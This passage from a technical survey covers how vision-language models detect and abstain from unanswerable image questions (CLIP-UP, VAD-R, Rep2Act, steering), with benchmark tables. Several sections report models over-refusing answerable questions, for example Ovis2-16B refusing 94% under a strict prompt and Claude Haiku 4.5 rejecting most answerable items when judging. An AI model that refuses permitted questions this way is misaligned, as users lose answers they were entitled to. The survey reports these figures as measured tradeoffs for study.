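| Phi-3.5-Vision | 47.9 / 52.8 / 60.6 | 56.7 / 52.7 / 63.0 | 56.5 / 56.7 / 63.2 |
| InternVL3-1B | 51.1 / 46.2 / 56.1 | 58.4 / 47.1 / 58.5 | 53.1 / 56.2 / 61.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.7 / 73.2 / 74.2 | 79.3 / 78.8 / 81.5 | 72.8 / 80.9 / 82.0 |
| Ovis2-16B | 66.8 / 72.6 / 75.1 | 80.0 / 78.9 / 83.8 | 83.2 / 82.3 / 82.9 |
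| Average | 53.3 / 57.8 / 61.6 | 64.8 / 61.3 / 67.3 | 62.9 / 63.7 / 66.1 |

On average, the vector alone scores 4.5 points higher than LoRA on missing answers but less than one point higher on wrong images. This is somewhat surprising, since the vector signals whether the question and image match. There may be less room for improvement on wrong images because the LoRA models already reject 81% to 96% of them. The four products also give the language model a separate comparison for each option, which suits the missing-answer questions.

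The training data also differ. The LoRA results for the two LLaVA models come from the recipe of Miyai and colleagues, which uses 10,000 examples, whereas CLIP-UP uses 1,398. When Vardi and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on CLIP-UP's smaller set, it reached 47.0%, about four points below the vector alone. The training procedures still differed. For instance, CLIP-UP's first epoch explicitly pushes apart the vectors for answerable and unanswerable questions.

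Rejecting more questions also lowers accuracy on answerable ones. On 1,000 ordinary questions from another benchmark, SEED-Bench, the vector with LoRA lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 6.1 points. On MM-UPD's logical reasoning questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP-UP refused about 40% of the answerable ones, compared with 13% for InternVL3-8B and 6% for Ovis2-16B. Vardi and colleagues expected difficulty with these questions because Structure-CLIP is poor at judging such texts.

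### Results on open questions

For open questions, Vardi and colleagues trained on 650 pairs from TDIUC, a dataset that includes questions unrelated to the image. They tested on 2,500 pairs from RGQA, drawn equally from its four subsets. Dual accuracy here requires the model to answer one question about an image correctly and reject another about the same image.

| Model | Original | Prompt | LoRA | Vector | Vector and LoRA |
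|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.2 | 9.6 | 31.8 | 28.4 | 32.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 9.8 | 22.6 | 38.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 6.7 | 18.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 40.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 7.5 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 10.9 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 42.9 |
| Ovis2-16B | 8.7 | 26.6 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |

When prompted for a word or short phrase, the original models rejected only 9% to 15% of the unanswerable questions. Telling them to reply "I cannot answer" when information was insufficient helped some models but made Ovis2-16B refuse too often. Its rejection rate rose to 94%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 70% to 29%.

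The vector's advantage is smaller on RGQA than on multiple-choice questions. It beats LoRA on two of the six models when used alone and on five when combined with LoRA, where the average gain over all six is 2.3 points. Half of RGQA's unanswerable questions were selected by CLIP similarity, which could have favoured a method based on CLIP. But the average gain is also 2.3 points on the edited questions, which did not depend on CLIP. Vardi and colleagues combine the easy and hard edits in that figure, so it does not show whether the signal specifically helps with a wrong colour or relation.

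Training transferred unevenly across the test sets. On TDIUC, the models trained with LoRA, the vector or both rejected at least 98% of the unanswerable questions in nearly every case. On TUBench's questions about photographs, where the missing detail is often small or hidden, Ovis2-16B had a dual accuracy of 2.8% with LoRA, 38.4% with the vector and 5.2% with both. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 31.6% with the vector, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 74.4% to 44.8%. The paper does not explain why adding LoRA removed most of the vector's benefit for Ovis2-16B.

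### The hypothesis of missing alignment information

Vardi and colleagues suggest that CLIP-UP works because answering models lack information about whether the text and image match as a whole. LLaVA uses an image encoder from CLIP but takes the features of individual image patches from the second-to-last layer, and InternVL3 takes its features from layer 45 of 48. CLIP's contrastive loss acts on a single summary vector from the last layer. Structure-CLIP gives CLIP-UP this summary vector for the image and a corresponding one for the text.

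A direct test is to get a matching score from an answering model. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced a method that puts a caption into the question "Does this figure show ...?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared this score for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the similarity score from CLIP, which uses the same frozen image encoder.

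| Test | Chance | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeTrue, separating matched from mismatched pairs (AUROC) | 50 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| SugarCrepe, choosing the true caption | 50 | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| Winoground, same words in a different order | 25 | 27.8 | 39.8 |
| What'sUp, object on the left or right | 25 | 1.9 | 93.2 |

LLaVA did better on all four, so the patch features and the language model together contain more usable information about a match than CLIP's similarity does. SeeTrue is the most relevant because its score compares pairs across different images, as a rule for accepting questions would have to. Other answering models also did better than CLIP. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), for example, InstructBLIP scored 28.5 on a stricter version of Winoground, and CLIP scored 7.8.

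Li and colleagues also retrained LLaVA with only the summary vector as its image input. Its accuracy at telling left from right fell from 68.9% to 8.7%, well below chance. The summary vector therefore contains less information, at least about positions, than the patches LLaVA already receives.

This evidence suggests that the model already has information about whether an image and text match. But LLaVA was asked directly whether a caption matched, and it may not make that comparison when it answers an ordinary question, even though classifiers can find signs of answerability in the hidden states of such models. An explicit match signal could then help by prompting the model to use the information it already has.

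### Separating the labels from the signal

CLIP-UP gives the model both labelled unanswerable questions and a match signal. To separate their effects, Vardi and colleagues replaced the signal with a constant, so that training produced the same vector for all questions. They also tried four similarity scores in place of the four products, and plain CLIP in place of Structure-CLIP. All these tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the table gives dual accuracy on MM-UPD.

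| Extra input | Missing answer | Wrong options | Wrong image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no training | 1.6 | 12.7 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| The same learned vector for every question | 43.1 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| Four similarities from Structure-CLIP | 42.4 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Four products from plain CLIP | 35.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| Four products from Structure-CLIP | 47.8 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 51.2 |

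The constant vector accounts for 40 of the 46 points gained. It contains nothing about the image or question, so the model must have used information it already had to tell good questions from spoiled ones. The vector works like an instruction optimised by training. Its content matters, because random noise in the same place had no effect on the model's behaviour.

The Structure-CLIP signal adds the other six points, and eight on wrong images. Each average has a margin of error of about 2.3 points because the number of test questions is limited, so the six-point gain is probably real. The LoRA experiments support this, since the second version of CLIP-UP scored 49.0% with a constant signal and 53.1% with the real one. The 2.6-point gain from four similarities is less certain.

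Plain CLIP did worse than no signal. With it, the model rejected 81.0% of the spoiled questions, about as many as with Structure-CLIP (80.3%), but accuracy on the answerable ones was only 47.9%, compared with 59.7% for Structure-CLIP. Vardi and colleagues suspect that a weakly related signal disturbs training. Training could have set $W$ to zero, which would have removed the plain CLIP signal and reproduced the constant vector. Its failure to do so suggests overfitting, which is plausible for a layer with 3,072 inputs and only 1,398 examples. The result therefore does not prove that plain CLIP's vectors contain nothing useful about answerability.

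It also does not prove that the altered captions caused the difference. Structure-CLIP was also fine-tuned on ordinary COCO captions, and many of CLIP-UP's training questions were written from COCO captions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on COCO captions alone raised CLIP's accuracy by four points on attributes and nearly seven on relations. The missing control is a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO without altered captions.

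Structure-CLIP's signal is also a poor detector by itself. Using a simple classifier trained only on the products to decide when LLaVA should refuse gave a dual accuracy of 25.3%, far below that of the constant vector. The classifier consistently accepted only 46% of the answerable questions.

The kind of labelled example mattered more than the similarity signal. A projection trained only on wrong images scored 52.0% on wrong images but 9.3% on missing answers. One trained only on missing answers scored 59.2% on missing answers and 32.6% on wrong images. In an earlier version of CLIP-UP, Vardi and colleagues used a separate projection for each kind and another module to combine them. Miyai and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-34B on wrong images did not teach it to notice missing answers.

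No such ablation exists for open questions or for the stronger models. Training a constant vector on the same TDIUC pairs and testing it on RGQA would show whether any of CLIP-UP's improvement on RGQA depends on comparing the question with the image.

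## Unanswerability recognised internally but not acted on: VAD-R

CLIP-UP's constant vector suggested that the answering model already had some information about which questions it could answer. He and Chen looked for this information directly in *From Knowing to Abstaining*. They built a benchmark, VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales), compared models' answers to its questions with their judgments of whether those questions are answerable, and searched the models' hidden states for signs of answerability.

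### Removing shortcuts from the questions

A model can sometimes identify an unanswerable question without comparing it with the image. For example, if a benchmark makes questions unanswerable by deleting the correct option, the shorter list may reveal that a question is unanswerable. To measure such shortcuts, He and Chen gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the text alone (the question and any answer options) or the image alone. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal features to predict whether the item was answerable. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

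| Benchmark | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, all | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| MM-UPD, missing answer | 99.8 | 57.4 |
| MM-UPD, wrong options | 98.1 | 50.0 |
| MM-UPD, wrong image | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.9 | 50.1 |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| VAD-R | 48.2 | 47.6 |

Two of MM-UPD's three kinds of flaw are almost fully predictable from the text. This may have helped CLIP-UP's constant vector on those questions, but it cannot explain the vector's gain on questions paired with the wrong image, because that flaw can't be detected from the question alone.

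VAD-R uses unedited photographs and removes text shortcuts in four steps:

1. The language model Qwen3.5-122B wrote questions about photographs from DOCCI, a collection with detailed descriptions. It also wrote an explanation for each question and, if the question was unanswerable, labelled what was missing. After a quality check, 30,386 questions remained.
2. A classifier tried to predict each label from the question alone. He and Chen kept the 8,357 questions on which it did worst, including 4,066 labelled unanswerable.
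3. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked those 4,066 against the photographs, and 926 passed.
4. An equal number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852, with 1,226 for training, 326 for development and 300 for testing.

The 48% for VAD-R does not firmly show that the questions lack text cues, because the filter used features from the same Qwen model as the final check, and another text model might still find some. The final classifier was also trained on only 300 questions, compared with 15,245 for all of MM-UPD. UNK-VQA's 54% is more convincing, because its classifier was trained on about 11,000 questions and still did no better than always guessing "unanswerable".

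Models wrote and checked the labels, so some are wrong. One person reviewed 100 test items and found 93 correct, six incorrect and one borderline.

Only 9.5% of the unanswerable questions are about something absent from the photograph. In 52%, the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44% it is hidden (a question can have several labels). For example, one question is about the number on a distant blue billboard, which is in the photograph but illegible. Most of the unanswerable questions therefore fit their images, so even a perfect image-text matching score would not flag them.

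### Answering compared with judging

He and Chen tested eleven models on the questions in two ways. In the first, the model received only the photograph and question. In the second, it had to answer yes or no to "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The table gives percentages for the two groups and for seven of the models.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined when answering | Unanswerable, identified when judging | Answerable, accepted when judging |
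|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3 | 94.9 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7 | 49.7 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 90.1 |

When answering, the open models attempted every answerable question and the closed models attempted 98%. Both were much stricter when judging answerability, which explains part of the rise in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 62% of the answerable questions, so its 98.7% on the unanswerable ones is weak evidence that it could tell them apart. But accuracy over all questions, answerable and unanswerable, also rose, from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones.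 The clearest case is GPT-5.4-mini, which judged about 90% of each type correctly but abstained on only 12% of the unanswerable questions when answering.

Qwen3.6-27B's 96.7% is partly due to how the benchmark was built, since it kept only unanswerable questions that this model had already judged unanswerable. Qwen3.6-27B also decided whether each direct response counted as an abstention. The three closed models had neither role, and the gap is just as large for them.

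The gap was widest for counting. Every model declined fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B declined none of them, though it declined 67% of the unanswerable questions about location.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, found a similar gap on simulated videos. In some, a wall hides a collision, and others stop before the outcome is clear. Each has a matching video in which the outcome is visible. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention on the unanswerable videos from 30% to 83%, while its false abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort went from 10% to 57%, and its false abstentions from 0.6% to 1.4%. As with the strong instruction in MM-AQA, the models used evidence that they had mostly ignored under an ordinary prompt. False abstentions may have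 risen more on VAD-R because its instruction was worded strictly ("reliably") or because its questions were more debatable.

### Reading answerability from the hidden states

The judging results show that a model can identify many unanswerable questions when asked to, but not whether the same information is present when the model is simply asked the question. To find out, He and Chen examined the hidden state of the last prompt token, the vector that a layer computes just before the model begins its response.

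For one layer, let $\mu_A$ be the average hidden state over the answerable training questions and $\mu_U$ the average over the unanswerable ones. The direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1, is

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_A-\mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A-\mu_U\rVert_2}.$$

A new question $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$ gets the score

$$z(x) = \frac{(h(x)-c)^\top \hat d}{\sigma}, \qquad c = \tfrac12(\mu_A+\mu_U),$$

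where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores on the training questions. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with $\mu_A = (4, 2)$ and $\mu_U = (1, -2)$. Then $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = (2.5, 0)$. A question with the state $(2, -1)$ would have a projection of $-0.5\times0.6 - 1\times0.8 = -1.1$ before scaling, which is on the unanswerable side.

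He and Chen computed a direction from the judging prompt and used it to score the hidden states from direct answering. At layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUROC on the development questions was 90.0%, compared with 92.0% for the hidden states from judging. At layer 22 of the 7B model, the figures were 94.0% and 94.5%. (Layer 22 was the best layer on these same questions, so its figures may be slightly high.)

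The hidden states therefore separated the two groups well just before the model started to answer, but the 3B model still answered 87% of the unanswerable test questions.

### What a successful probe shows

A classifier of this kind, called a probe, learns from labelled examples to predict the label from the hidden state. Its success does not show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about answerability itself. For instance, a small or blurred object makes an answer uncertain, so the probe might be detecting that uncertainty instead. But the near-chance results for the question or image alone suggest that the probe relies on more than wording or image quality.

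In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from an object in each of 452 photographs and asked models whether the part was visible. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe separated the edited photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the model's own immediate answer. But as Luo and colleagues point out, the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing part. This is more plausible because the probe already worked at the second layer. VAD-R avoids the problem because its photographs are unedited.

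A probe that detects answerability in general should also work on other benchmarks, but the evidence for this is much weaker. He and Chen tested an existing probe that uses the model's scores for its first output token. With the 3B model, its AUROC was 90.7% on VAD-R but 57.1% on TUBench and 55.6% on UNK-VQA. The AUROC of their own trained method fell from 93.0% on VAD-R to 57.2% on TUBench and 57.7% on UNK-VQA. Much of what these methods learned was evidently specific to VAD-R.

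Probes transferred better in *TRAPSBench*. Pramono and colleagues trained a probe on one kind of missing evidence and tested it on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. It changed little when they limited the unanswerable videos to those the model had answered, so the probe was not simply detecting abstentions. However, all the videos came from the same simulator, and they chose the best layer for each test using the test labels.

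On VAD-R, Qwen2.5-VL seems to have information about whether the image and text match but not use it, whereas Vardi and colleagues suggested that answering models lack this information. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in CLIP-UP's ablation, judged only 63% of the VAD-R questions correctly and may lack information that newer models have. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine open models and distinguished failures to register a missing image from cases where the image changed the answer probabilities but not the answer. The pattern of failures differed strongly between models.

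The two explanations also concern different kinds of unanswerable question. CLIP-UP's signal measures whether a question fits an image, while most VAD-R questions fit the image but ask for a detail that nobody could make out. A model could therefore lack a good matching signal and still contain information about whether a detail is legible.

### An answer-or-abstain token

He and Chen suggest that ordinary training rewards answers so heavily that models answer even when their hidden states indicate insufficient evidence. Their method, Rep2Act, makes the decision explicit. The model first outputs the token A (answerable) or U (unanswerable), then an explanation, and finally an answer or a refusal. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

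- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}}$ trains a small classifier to predict answerability from the hidden states of the later layers.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max(0,\, \gamma - s(v_A - v_U))$ pushes apart the raw scores $v_A$ and $v_U$ of the two decision tokens. The sign $s$ is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and the margin $\gamma$ is 1. If an unanswerable question gets $v_A = 2.0$ and $v_U = 2.4$, the decision is right but the lead is only 0.4, so the loss is 0.6.
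- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = \max(0,\, \delta - g)$ ties the response to the decision. Here $g$ measures how much less probable the correct explanation and response become when the decision token is flipped, and $\delta$ is the required difference. This discourages the model from choosing U and then answering anyway.

At test time, Rep2Act combines the classifier's probability with the probability from the two token scores and uses the result to choose which token the model continues from.

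With Rep2Act, the share of test questions on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly between answering and declining rose from 56.67% to 86.33%. For the 7B version, it rose from 59.33% to 88.67%. This measure does not check whether the answers are right. The 3B model declined 86% of the unanswerable questions, but also 13% of the answerable ones, all of which it had previously attempted. With 300 test questions, its accuracy has a margin of error of about four points.

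As with CLIP-UP, most of the gain came from labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning without a decision token reached 77.67%, which accounts for about 21 of the 30 points the 3B model gained.

Reading the hidden states at test time added little. The trained 3B model classified 86.33% of the questions correctly using only the two token scores, and adding the hidden-state classifier raised this to 87.33%, a difference of three questions. It made no difference for the 7B model. In a separate experiment, He and Chen trained the model to match its direct-answering projections to those from judging, but accuracy rose by only two questions. They explain that this training affects the A or U decision only indirectly. Another possible explanation is that the direction predicts answerability but has little influence on the model's decision.

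Rep2Act also transferred poorly. The share of questions correctly answered or declined rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen emphasise that with TUBench's own prompts, the 3B model's average F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions was slightly higher than GPT-4o's (53.3 against 52.2). But the gains on TUBench came from code, geometry and tables. On its photographs, which are closest to VAD-R, Rep2Act lowered the accuracy of answerability decisions from 71.4% to 68.2%.

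### Instructions, fine-tuning and steering

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) compared ways of changing how often a model refuses to answer, using 900 unanswerable questions from MoHoBench. One was steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states while it runs. The table gives the percentage of questions refused.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to refuse without enough evidence | Supervised fine-tuning, ordinary prompt | Steering, ordinary prompt |
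|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 87.7 | 21.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 90.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 94.9 | 39.9 |

Without an instruction, the models refused 28%, 63% and 71% of the questions with a false premise, but 1% to 6% of the subjective or philosophical ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 71% is far above its 18.5% on VAD-R. The two benchmarks define and grade refusals differently, but a false premise may also be easier to notice than an illegible or hidden detail.

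A model can refuse to answer without recognising that evidence is missing. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points for both InternVL3 models and raised them by 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the image and question stayed the same. After fine-tuning, up to 31% of InternVL3-2B's responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer.

Suresh and colleagues computed their steering vector as the average hidden state for questions the model had refused minus the average for questions it had answered. Since every question was unanswerable, the vector represents the difference between refusing and answering, not between unanswerable and answerable questions. A random vector and one made from shuffled labels did not reliably increase refusals, so the increase was specific to this direction. They caution that this does not show the model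 normally uses the direction to compute answerability. The steered models never refused a request to describe an image, but this is a weak test for unnecessary refusals because almost any image can be described.

*TRAPSBench* used a direction based on answerability itself, the difference between videos with and without enough evidence. Adding this direction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed abstention, but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The added abstentions were mistakes, since the videos were answerable, so this experiment does not show that steering improves the model's judgement.

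A direction that predicts abstention well may be less effective at producing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared prediction and steering in text-only language models. A probe transferred from one model to another kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. On uncertain errors, a transferred steering direction increased abstention by only 30% to 79% as much as the second model's own direction did.

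### Steering a few features in LLaVA

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered smaller components of the hidden state in LLaVA-1.6. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions called features. To find relevant features, they took 5,000 answerable GQA questions and made 20,000 unanswerable ones by pairing questions with other images, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the correct option. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it chose the right answer, and for the opposite pattern.

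At test time, their method strengthens three features associated with abstention and weakens three associated with answering. The change is larger when the abstention features are already active, which limits unnecessary refusals. In the table below, the UNK-VQA scores are the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, and the other scores are dual accuracy. The last column gives the best result among the simpler methods they tried, such as prompting or rejecting low-confidence answers.

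| Test | Original | *Dr. No* | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| MM-UPD, missing answer | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| MM-UPD, wrong options | 37.2 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| MM-UPD, wrong image | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |

Randomly chosen features left the scores almost unchanged, at 35.6 on UNK-VQA and an average of 38.1 on MM-UPD (38.4 without steering), so the choice of features mattered. On UNK-VQA, steering with the selected features raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. Steering the whole hidden state without the autoencoder scored 38.2, so the sparse features added little there.

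On MM-UPD, feature steering beat the simpler methods only on questions paired with the wrong image. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that the features mainly capture incompatibility between the question, its options and the image. When only the correct option is missing, the image and question still fit each other, and low confidence in the answer is a better sign that the question is unanswerable. Unlike VAD-R, these tests do not measure how often LLaVA abstains spontaneously, because they offered an explicit option to abstain.

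### Where the internal signal comes from

None of these experiments traces the signal to a pretraining objective, because they all start from finished models. ITM does not seem necessary for the signal, since the features in *Dr. No* come from LLaVA-1.6, which had no ITM training. Those features may result from contrastive pretraining of the image encoder, next-token prediction, instruction tuning or a combination of these.

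He and Chen attribute the gap between the internal signal and the answers to training that rewards answering, but this explanation is also untested. Suresh and colleagues' fine-tuning results show that further training can change refusal rates dramatically, but not which earlier stage made the models so willing to answer. Researchers could test whether it was instruction tuning by applying the same probe before and after that stage. If abstention fell but the hidden states still separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well, instruction tuning would be the likely cause.

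The closest evidence for a link to ITM still comes from LXMERT, whose internal features distinguished unrelated questions even though its answer head accepted them. Probing models pretrained with and without ITM would test that link, but VAD-R is poorly suited to this comparison because few of its questions mention something absent from the photograph.
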